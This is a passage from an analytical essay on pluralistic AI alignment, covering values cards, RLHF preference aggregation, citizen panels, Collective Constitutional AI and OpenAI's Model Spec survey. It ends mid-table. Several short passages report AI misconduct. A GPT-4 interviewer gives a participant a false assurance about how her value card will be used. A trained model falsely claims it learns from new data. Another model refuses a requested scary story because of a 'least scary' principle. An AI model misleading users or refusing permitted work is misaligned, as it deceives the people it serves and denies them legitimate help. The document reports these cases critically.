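The method used GPT-4 at nearly every stage, to interview participants, write the cards, decide which cards were the same and compose the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues call the method's susceptibility to model bias an obvious drawback and would like to replace the stories with real ones from users' conversations.

The one interview they publish in full shows how this influence can work. A woman began by writing that ChatGPT should tell the girl to do what Jesus would want, and that abortion was murder. After several questions, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which would have ChatGPT help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her. She accepted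 it, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

The chatbot's assurance was wrong. The Meaning Alignment Institute, where Klingefjord and Edelman work, wanted to train a single model for every political and cultural group. The transcript shows no change to the card, which still covers all religions. In the graph, another card, "Faith-anchored personal growth", then ranked above hers. It emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Many believers would consider that wiser, but she might think it describes a different religion.

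Edelman and colleagues write that in long conversations it becomes hard to distinguish what users would have reported unprompted from what a model suggested and they simply accepted. They raise this as an objection to methods that record values as free text, but it also applies to an interview that ends in a values card. No published study seems to have measured the effect. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning people to interviewers built on different models and comparing the cards. More simply, the housing office could show each tenant her finished card a week later, next to her first message, and ask which one she stands by.

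### From the graph to a trained model

Klingefjord and colleagues left training to later work. They suggest that software could identify the context at each point in a conversation and look up the winning card. People or a model would then rate how well each answer follows that card, and the ratings could train a reward model in the usual way. Any of these steps could go wrong. For example, if the software mistakes a frightened tenant for an angry one, it will apply the wrong card, even if people chose the cards carefully.

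A follow-up project produced a model, but apparently did not train it on the Americans' graph. According to a Meaning Alignment Institute project page, the training data came from a "large-scale synthetic moral graph". In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data, fine-tune an open model, test it with crowdworkers and publish a paper. The final report on that grant gives no results.

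The Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small model released in 2024 and based on Meta's Llama 3.1, labels parts of its answers with the consideration behind them. For instance, it can link a sentence about extreme sports to the feeling of being fully alive. A language model derived these considerations from invented and collected questions, so the training data uses the format of the values cards but doesn't come from interviews. The labels could help users see what an answer is meant to do, although a model can attach a label that had no influence on what it wrote. WiseLLama-8B has no accompanying paper.

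The 89.1 percent therefore measures how people felt about an interview and a diagram. The institute notes in its report that participants had never used a model trained on the graph, and it expects satisfaction to fall once such a model does things some of them dislike. At the end of 2025, Edelman and colleagues still described structured approaches to values as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

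### Values in a formal knowledge graph

A moral graph already resembles a knowledge graph. Its arrow about motivation could be written as a triple with a qualifier:

```
Inspiring Discipline | less wise than | Igniting Curiosity | context: motivation
```

But the cards at either end contain ordinary prose, which only a person or a language model can interpret. Other researchers would make the values themselves formal. *Neurosymbolic Value-Inspired AI (Why, What, and How)* (Sheth and Roy, 2023) proposes a "neurosymbolic" system, which combines a neural network that recognises patterns with a knowledge graph of social norms and a set of rules and laws. The network would handle routine decisions. In difficult cases, such as a bicycle suddenly entering a self-driving car's lane, another component would call on a reasoning program that consults the graph and the rules.

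People could read and correct the values as easily as other statements in a graph, and an auditor could see which rule led to a decision. However, this was only a design in 2023, and Sheth and Roy did not test it.

They also differ from Hitzig and Klingefjord in wanting experts and public authorities to define the values. Their concern is that the preferences of a large population may contain biases that need checking first. This is reasonable, but experts have biases too.

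Sheth and Roy require each value to have one precise meaning. This is useful because it would force designers to decide which kind of truthfulness they want. It would also settle any disagreement about the meaning in favour of whoever writes the definition, unless the graph stores several definitions and records who holds each.

The housing office could use formal rules where the law is precise, such as on how much notice a landlord must give before an eviction. A rule for when to encourage a frightened tenant to confront her landlord would be much harder to write. For decisions like that, the office could store tenants' reasons in their own words, with a rating and a note of the situation, and let tenants correct any summary a model makes.

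## Combining conflicting preferences during training

Suppose 100 tenants compare two of the chatbot's answers about a broken boiler. Sixty prefer answer A, which suggests reporting the landlord to the city, and 40 prefer answer B, which suggests a polite letter. Developers usually train a single reward model on everyone's choices, so it has to give each answer one score even though the tenants disagree.

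### How a small majority takes over

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links choices to scores. If the two answers have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that somebody picks A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices in the dataset. For a 60 percent majority, the gap between the scores is

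$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

The gap would be the same if all 100 tenants found the answers almost equally good and each picked A six times out of ten. The formula assumes a population like that, so it treats disagreement between people as inconsistency in one person's choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this imaginary person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

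The next stage of training makes the split much more lopsided. The developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing from the original model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a known formula for the result of perfect training. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this method.) If λ is the weight of the penalty, then

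$$\text{new odds of A} = \text{original odds of A} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$$

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty weight is 0.1, training raises the odds of answer A to 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A about 98 percent of the time. Without the penalty, it would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51 percent.

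A penalty weight of 1 would reproduce the 60–40 split only if the original model gave both answers equally often. If the original model gave A 90 percent of the time, the trained model would give A 93 percent of the time. In two small models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the original odds were usually extremely uneven, perhaps because a long answer is less probable than a short one. In the worst case, which they call "preference collapse", minority preferences have almost no effect on the trained model.

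The proposed remedy is a different penalty, which encourages variety instead of closeness to the original model, so that the trained model gives A 60 percent of the time. This penalty reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29 percent in one model and 41 percent in the other. In its pure form, it also made one of them write mostly nonsense, so a limited version applies it only to answers that had a reasonably high probability under the original model.

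Reproducing the split is not obviously better for tenants. If the chatbot always suggests reporting the landlord, 60 of the 100 get the answer they prefer. If it chooses between the two answers at random in a 60–40 ratio, an average of 52 do. Random answers would be more useful to a researcher simulating tenants' opinions than to a tenant who wants her heating back.

### How the favourite answer can lose

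A third answer, C, suggests waiting another week. The same 60 tenants rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 fear that they could lose their homes because of an inspection, and rank them B, C, A.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled reward model puts answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. With three answers, each person gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second:

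| Answer | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, report the landlord | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B, send a letter | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C, wait | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The letter gets the highest score, although 60 percent of tenants prefer reporting to both alternatives. If tenants compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that 58 percent will choose the letter over reporting, but only 40 percent do. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained chatbot would suggest the letter about 95 percent of the time.

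This outcome is defensible, since nobody ranks the letter last, while 40 people rank reporting last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours widely acceptable answers over divisive ones, though critics say this rewards blandness.

The result also depends heavily on answer C, waiting, which is harder to defend. Nobody put waiting first, and everybody prefers the letter to it, but without it on the list, reporting would win by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues describe a similar problem with near-duplicate answers. A model often words one answer in many ways, and the number of versions can change the scores of other answers.

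Data cleaning can also change which answer wins. Developers often replace a split vote with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues show that this amounts to using a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under that rule, reporting would come first.

The Borda count can reward dishonesty too. If the 60 tenants pretended to prefer waiting to the letter, the letter would drop to 80 points and reporting would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have the same incentive. A crowdworker paid by the task probably doesn't care enough about the outcome to lie, but an organised group of landlords might.

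### Strong preferences that comparisons miss

A vote for one answer over another doesn't record how much the choice matters to the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, mostly from high-income families. The high-income applicants would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly, but a few low-income applicants may never learn how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the answer with the highest average benefit. They also note that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

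Gölz and colleagues measure the loss as distortion:

$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average benefit}}{\text{average benefit that the trained model provides}}$$

Each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and a number β describes how reliably people pick the answer that is worth more to them. If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

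$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At β = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99 percent of the time, and the limit is about 2.5.

The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. Suppose that 20 of the 100 tenants rent without a contract. A warning that inspections can lead to eviction is worth 1 to them, and every other answer is worth 0. To the other 80, the warning is worth 0 and every other answer is worth 0.1. At β = 5, the 20 nearly always pick the warning, and the 80 pick it 38 percent of the time. Overall, the warning wins half its comparisons, as does every other answer. Its average benefit is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others, but a developer who sees only the pooled comparisons cannot tell that it is the better answer.

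Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for the mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes, instead of scoring answers. Among the three boiler answers, it would choose reporting. Ordinary RLHF has a weaker guarantee. At β = 5, its distortion can exceed 2.5, but stays below about 6.4 if there is no limit on how far the model can depart from the original. With such a limit, the worst case grows exponentially with β, partly because people may have compared mostly answers that the model rarely gives.

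These are worst cases in invented populations, and real losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups, defined for example by age or coffee expertise. Nash learning for the whole population left the worst-served group with a distortion of 1.28 on average. Serving the coffees at random did better, at 1.12. Their method, which adapts the mix to the groups each user belongs to, achieved 1.08.

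Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgment after seeing some of the data, which may make their method look better than it is. The population-wide method's failure is still informative, because that method raised the average benefit while making several groups worse off than random coffee would have.

### Alternatives to one pooled score

Most alternatives to fitting one score to everybody's choices require developers to know who made each choice.

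| Method | Objective | Data it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate or personalised reward models | Answers that suit each group or person | Who made each choice, and who is using the system | Few comparisons per group, and less privacy |
| MaxMin training | The best result for the worst-off group | A reward model for each group | A lower average, and sensitivity to errors about one group |
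| Predicting a distribution of views | An estimate of how much people differ over an answer | Ordinary comparisons | Somebody must still decide what to do about the disagreement |
| Weighting by a citizen panel | Influence in line with each group's share of the population | Annotators' demographics and census figures | Less weight on much of the data, and small groups can still lose |

A separate model for every group would be expensive, so researchers look for ways to share data between groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes PAL, which learns one shared space of preferences and adapts the reward to each person or subgroup. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes Group Preference Optimization, which adapts one model to a group using a few examples.

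*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for one minority at a time. It drops the comparisons where the minority agrees with a general reward model and gives less weight to those where the two disagree. Dropping the agreements saves effort, but a model trained only on a group's differences from everyone else may exaggerate them.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) borrows its objective from the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. Leaving out the penalty, training looks for the model π that maximises

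$$\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(\pi)\big]$$

where $r_u$ is the score from group *u*'s reward model. Suppose that a tenant's first choice is worth 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0. A chatbot that always suggests the letter gives the 40 tenants 1 and the 60 tenants 0.5, so the worst-off group is the majority. MaxMin training would suggest reporting a third of the time, which gives both groups 0.67. The average over all tenants drops from 0.70 to 0.67.

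This calculation assumes that 0.5 means the same for both groups. That may not be true of Bradley-Terry scores, because the gaps between a group's scores are larger when its members choose more consistently. A developer could mistake a group's indecision for a mild preference, or the reverse.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer. The range is narrow when everyone finds an answer mediocre and wide when half the annotators love it and half hate it. The method doesn't require annotators' identities, so developers can use it on old datasets to find answers that people should review. *MixDPO* (2026) similarly lets the strength of preferences vary during training, though datasets rarely record that strength.

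Applied to the boiler rankings, these methods would produce quite different chatbots. The table ignores the penalty for departing from the original model:

| Method | What the chatbot suggests |
|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | The letter |
| Majority labels, then one reward model | Reporting |
| Nash learning | Reporting |
| MaxMin training | The letter two times in three, otherwise reporting |
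| Matching tenants' first choices | Reporting 60 percent of the time, the letter 40 percent |
| A separate model for each group | Reporting to the 60, the letter to the 40 |

### A citizen panel drawn from PRISM

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) chose panel members from PRISM's participants by lottery, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do. They set quotas for US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet every quota within 10 percent had 145 people.

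They trained three sizes of Meta's Llama model on different selections of the data:

| Training data | People | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 |
| Hard panel, one panel drawn by lot | 145 | 5,737 |
| Soft panel, everyone weighted by their chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 |

For the test, GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the 75 principles from Anthropic's public vote. It then ranked the trained models' answers to each question five times by how well they followed the principles. Among the largest models, the hard panel's model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 61.8 percent of the time and the one trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6 percent of the time. The soft panel's model beat the model trained on all of PRISM 52.0 percent of the time. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes.

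Better representation can hardly explain the difference between the two panels, though Sana and colleagues attribute the gains to it. They prove that the soft panel's training objective equals the hard panel's objective averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, so the two should have done about equally well if representation were the main cause. The hard panel may have been a lucky draw, and training on several panels would show how much the draw affects the results.

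Repetition is another possible cause. Every model received the same number of training updates, so the hard panel's comparisons came up about ten times as often. Sana and colleagues checked this by training for fewer steps, and the gaps narrowed slightly but the order didn't change. The soft panel's weighting also gives people equal influence within each demographic category, however many comparisons they contributed, while training on all of PRISM does not. This difference could instead explain the soft panel's small gain.

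The panel had the demographics of US adults, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. The experiment shows that the choice of annotators measurably changes a model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that a lottery is the best way to choose them.

### Inclusion and safety

Some developers may worry that including more views makes a model less safe, because some annotators tolerate answers that others find harmful. Ali and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how the treatment of disagreement affects this. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, typically three people per answer. Raters disagreed at least slightly about 85 percent of the time. Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining them in five ways:

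| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Keep the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53 percent better than majority voting, and Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusion improves safety. The comparison is partly unfair, because keeping every rating also produces more training examples, while keeping only unanimous answers leaves few. But averaging did almost as well with only one label per answer. Averaging probably helps because it still reflects one person's strong objection, which a majority vote discards. That is a good reason to stop using majority votes to label harm, though it doesn't show that the trained model retains the objectors' separate views.

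The clearest trade-off in the results was between toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on toxicity alone improved their toxicity score by 0.243, while models trained on both improved it by 0.159. Emotional awareness rose by a similar amount either way.

Their comparison of groups is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini scored models trained on white participants' ratings 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings. A developer who only maximised these scores would have a reason to drop the Black participants, but the result shows only that GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness is closer to the white participants' standard. Whether including more groups reduces safety therefore depends on who defines safety in the test.

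### Keeping several answers, and choosing whom to ask next

In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, people could accept several answers to a prompt. The answer in the first position won 57 of the 107 prompts, the second 36 and the third 14, but a majority accepted the first answer for 79 prompts, the second for 80 and the third for 73. Picking one winner per prompt made the third answers look unpopular when they were nearly as acceptable as the others. With only three judges per prompt, ties must have been common, and the rule for breaking them may explain much of the first answers' lead. A reward model trained on these winners would learn the tie-breaking rule as if it were a preference.

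Since human judgments are expensive, developers increasingly have AI models predict what people would choose. These predictions are worse for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* proposes collecting a limited number of human judgments where they help most. The method ranks possible questions by how wrong the AI's prediction is likely to be, how badly the predictions have served the person being asked so far, and any priority the developer has given to that person's group. The housing office, for example, might stop asking tenants with ordinary leases, whose answers a model predicts well, and ask those without contracts instead.

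In simulations, the method obtained true labels for 20 percent of the comparisons and used AI predictions for the rest. When it prioritized a chosen group and badly served people, it recovered 75 to 86 percent of the benefit of having true labels for everything. However, the people in these tests were synthetic personas. The method also estimates an AI model's errors by comparing it with other AI models. If they all misjudge people without contracts in the same way, the method will not detect the error and will have no basis for obtaining true labels from those people.

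### Objections to grouping, personalising and voting

Training a model on a group's preferences can stereotype the group's members. Ali and colleagues' participants agreed little about toxicity within each gender, political or ethnic group (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44), so a model trained on "what women find toxic" would misrepresent many women. Sana and colleagues admit that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Demographic labels are useful for checking whether a system serves some groups badly, but they are poor guides to what an individual wants. Personal models avoid the stereotype but require collecting much more data about each person.

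Personalisation can also reinforce what people already think. A tenant who never complains would get a chatbot that never suggests complaining, even when the law is on her side. It can hurt people outside the conversation too. If a landlord prefers answers that help him frighten tenants into leaving, a reward model trained on his choices will score those answers highly, and nothing in its data represents the tenants. Developers can limit these harms by personalising only tone and format, or by setting rules that no personal preference can override.

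Voting theory offers no perfect rule either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can meet four modest conditions:

- it works for any set of rankings;
- it follows a preference that everybody shares;
- no single person always gets their way;
- the choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

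The Borda count violates the last condition, which is why adding the option to wait changed the winner. Head-to-head votes, on the other hand, may not produce a winner at all. If three groups of equal size rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model trained with Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time.

Arrow's result means that a developer has to give up at least one desirable property when choosing a rule, though some rules can still be better than others. Developers should say which property they are giving up, but most have adopted the Borda count by accident.

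### Which method suits which disagreement

When tenants want the same thing but some misread an answer, pooling their choices makes sense because many of the errors cancel out. Questions of law shouldn't go to a vote.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three aims for handling disagreements about values. Overton pluralism presents a range of reasonable answers, steerable pluralism adopts a perspective on request, and distributional pluralism matches how often people hold each view. Overton pluralism suits the boiler question best because the chatbot can describe both the letter and the report, mention the risk of an inspection, and let the tenant decide. Steerable pluralism suits matters of taste, such as length and jokes, especially if users choose the setting themselves. Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys.

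Some defaults, such as which option the chatbot mentions first, have to serve everybody. Nash learning or a weighted panel is reasonable if those whose preferences are overridden lose little. If a small group could suffer serious harm, MaxMin training is safer, provided the developer knows who belongs to the group and has enough of their judgments. The office could also require the chatbot to warn about evictions whenever it mentions inspections, and this rule needs no reward model.

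None of these methods can settle a real conflict of interest, such as the one over landlords' complaint records. Separate models would each help one side against the other, and a model trained on pooled preferences would favor whichever group supplied more annotators. The city has to make the decision and put it in writing where both sides can challenge it.

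## Turning public input into written rules for a model

A developer's staff usually write the rules in its model specification, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked the public what those rules should be. Both times, the outcome depended heavily on what staff did with the replies.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to replace its own list of rules with one from the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

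1. They recruited 1,002 US adults. All of them had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam.
2. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements in a modified version of Polis, the online voting tool. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
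3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275.
4. They kept the statements that had the most support across different groups of voters.
5. They merged overlapping statements into 75 principles and reworded each as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. A model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices served as training data for the final model.

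The researchers trained a second model on Anthropic's existing constitution and kept everything else the same, so that any difference between the two models would come from the rules.

### Agreement across groups

For the fourth step, Polis first sorts people by how they vote. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two, one nearly twice the size of the other. (The printed sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the 1,002 participants.) Each statement *s* then gets a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the agreement rates of all the groups *g*:

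$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose tenants vote on two rules for the housing office's chatbot, and group A has twice as many members as group B:

| Rule | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All tenants agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always suggest reporting the landlord | 95% | 50% | 80% | 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 |
| Always offer to draft a letter | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 |

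The letter wins, although fewer tenants support it. Multiplying the rates makes it hard for a large group to outvote a smaller one, because one low rate drags down the whole score.

The score protects only people who are numerous and distinctive enough to form a cluster. Suppose group A has 668 members, ten of whom are disabled, and all ten object to a rule that everyone else agrees with. Group A's agreement rate falls to 98.5 percent, and the rule still scores 0.985. Huang and colleagues chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, for privacy reasons and to avoid claiming to speak for anyone, so they would not have seen such an objection.

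To set a cutoff, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. The lowest accepted score was 0.723, which a statement would reach if about 85 percent of each group agreed with it. The researchers wanted a list of similar length because it made the training more likely to work. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that the length of Anthropic's constitution limited how many of the public's ideas were included.

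### What the public's rules changed

The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model scored 72.3 and 85.6 percent, and the model with Anthropic's rules scored 72.4 and 85.2 percent. People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. Their harm ratings differed by 22 points, which corresponds to the higher-rated model winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The paper labels this rating "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is unclear which model was rated less harmful.

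The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ includes questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, and checks whether a model relies on a stereotype to answer them. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may come from a principle about accessibility for disabled people, which Anthropic's own list lacked.

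The lower bias is encouraging, but it may only reflect the model's reluctance to take positions. On a test of political opinions, the model trained on the public's rules refused to answer more often, probably because several of those rules demand objectivity. A model that declines to commit itself will also avoid stereotypes on BBQ. Although the rules came from the public, the refusals also made the model's answers resemble Americans' opinions slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group.

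None of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles. The researchers say they had no way to measure this and relied on examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the other model replied that it had no view on such controversial claims.

### How editing shaped the result

Before anyone voted, the researchers wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a good statement looked like. At least nine of the 21 appear in the public's constitution, either nearly word for word or merged with similar statements, although the researchers think the seeds hardly affected the outcome because voters had 275 statements to consider. Seven of the seeds came from Anthropic's constitution, and five of those are among the nine. The two constitutions share about half of their concepts, and some of that overlap comes from the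 seeds taken from Anthropic's constitution.

The researchers also removed statements that a model could not carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". That rule would have been pointless for a chatbot that could only write text, but an agent that can send email could report a crime. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles in September 2025 for agents that take actions in the world. Whether an agent should report crimes is now a practical question, so the public's votes on it would have been worth keeping.

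Merging duplicates in the public's list also removed information about how many people had proposed each idea. Repetition gives an idea more weight in training, and Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times. The researchers merged duplicates so that no idea would count extra just because several people had thought of it. That is fair if people repeated each other by accident, but less so if they repeated an idea because it mattered to them. The researchers mention weighting the principles by votes as an alternative.

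The strangest problems came from rewording public statements as principles. One principle reads "Choose the response that is least scary". Whoever proposed it may have meant only that AI should not frighten people, but the trained model refused to write a scary story when a user asked for one. Another principle favors the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement", which turned a hope about what AI would do into a rule about what a model should say about itself. When asked whether it could learn new things, the trained model replied "Absolutely!" and said that it became smarter as it saw more data. The other model correctly answered that it did not learn from new experiences.

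If the housing chatbot were trained on a tenants' rule against frightening answers, it could similarly leave out the warning that an inspection can lead to eviction. Tenants would notice this quickly if they saw some of the resulting answers, but participants in the US vote saw no examples of model behaviour. Huang and colleagues recommend showing such examples in future.

They also conclude that the public agrees on how chatbots should behave more than one might expect. On the median statement, the votes for and against differed by about three-quarters of all votes. But it is easy to agree that a model should be respectful. Disagreement starts when two principles conflict, and the list has no rule for that, which leaves the balance to the model. For example, one principle favors the least dangerous response, while another favors the response most willing to go along with questions "without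 filter".

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In the OpenAI survey described in *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked a model's answers and explained their choices. They did not read or comment on the Model Spec, OpenAI's model specification. OpenAI later derived rules from their responses. The survey also produced the CoVal dataset.

To compare people's choices with the Spec, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same answers by how well they followed the text. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

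The 80 percent figure probably overstates how far the public agrees with the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Ranker had already learned from human preference data, and that the Spec leaves much open to interpretation. Where the text was vague, the model may have chosen whatever people usually like. Running the same model without the Spec would have been a useful check. If it had still agreed with people nearly 80 percent of the time, the figure would be little evidence of public agreement with the Spec.

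The company then used two methods to look for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In the automated method, a reasoning model examined cases where people and the Ranker disagreed, proposed new wording, and tested whether that wording made the Ranker agree with people more often. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported those changes.

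The researcher sometimes understood people better than the automated version did. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. However, the automated version can handle many more replies than a researcher, who couldn't read those of a million people. It optimises agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, though, so a different model could lead to different proposals.

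### Which proposals became rules

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It was more willing to clarify the Spec's existing principles than to change them, and less willing to change rules that users and developers cannot override. In its release notes for 12 September 2025, OpenAI credited public input with several improvements to two parts of the Spec, one on safety limits and the other on honesty and objectivity.

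OpenAI held back changes on political persuasion and erotica for practical reasons, and it thinks the survey could not capture the trade-offs involved. Someone ranking a single political message can judge whether it is well written, but not the effect of a campaign sending a million tailored versions. Participants who approve of erotica for adults may not have considered whether a model can reliably keep it from children, or whether some users will become emotionally dependent on the model. The review also considered whether models could infer a user's intent and which product changes were already under way.

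These are good reasons for not turning survey results directly into rules. But people judged the answers in isolation because OpenAI designed the survey that way. OpenAI could have described the risk of mass persuasion to participants and asked again. Some would have changed their minds, and the others would have given better-informed views.

OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, and it admits that its interpretation may not match what they meant. A model had checked some proposals against participants' written reasons, but a person's reasons for preferring one answer to another don't establish that they want a general rule. Going back to the participants would have been cheap compared with recruiting them.

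OpenAI also focused on preferences that most participants shared and left disagreement for later research. The US vote had a similar result because the scoring removed statements that divided the two groups. Both methods are therefore best at finding rules that few people oppose, and the company still decides the contested questions.

### Public input in the companies' current documents

OpenAI's process for the Model Spec is mainly internal. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and representatives of several departments approve the final version. The company also learns from public criticism, feedback forms and what it calls deliberate efforts to gather democratic input.

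The release notes mention an effort to gather public input only for the September 2025 update. They describe three later updates, in October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no such effort for any of them. Some of these updates covered questions on which the public might have views, such as how a model should treat teenagers and how it should respond to people who become emotionally attached to it. The version of 29 October 2026 may still contain wording from the 2025 survey, but the notes up to August 2026 don't mention a second survey.

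Experts seem to have replaced the public as a source of input at Anthropic. When the company announced a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said it had received feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. For future versions, it expects to consult specialists in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. *Claude's Constitution* credits people "at Anthropic and beyond" and several Claude models. Neither the announcement nor the constitution mentions a public vote or survey.

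The new format also makes it harder to repeat Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, so the researchers could replace it with the public's list. The new one explains Anthropic's reasoning at length because Anthropic wants Claude to apply broad principles to unforeseen situations. A thousand people can't write an essay like that by voting on single sentences, but they could still vote on its "hard constraints", the few things Claude must never do, or judge sample answers to questions where the document is unclear.

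Anthropic let public input determine nearly all the rules for a research model, while OpenAI let it have a small influence on the rules for a product that people use. No company has let public input determine nearly all the rules for a product in use.

### AI agents that speak for people

Large consultations are slow, and people rarely have time for more than one. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take part on their behalf. An agent interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Each agent writes one message per round, after which another model drafts or revises a policy.

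In the first trial, the agents represented invented people, or personas, and wrote rules for groups of AI agents that work together. The 1,000 discussions produced very little disagreement. Every one ended at the earliest possible round, and 916 of the resulting policies required human approval for some kinds of action. The rule a persona most wanted appeared in its own group's policy 90 percent of the time, but it also appeared 69 percent of the time in the policy of a group the persona had not joined.

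The researchers therefore switched to a task that forces people to compete, dividing a budget among four priorities. For privacy, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and letting people own their data. If a person wants shares $p_i$ and the group settles on $q_i$, the similarity of the two budgets is

$$100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i} |p_i - q_i|$$

A person who wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and gets four equal shares has a similarity of 80.

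In 6,000 discussions between agents built on Google's Gemini models, the final budget's similarity to the wishes of each persona in the group averaged 75.0, compared with 68.8 for personas outside the group. Having an agent in the discussion therefore raised a persona's average score by about 6.2 points.

How a persona instructed its agent also had a sizeable effect:

| Change in the agent's instructions or position | Gain in similarity |
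|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | About 3.4 points |
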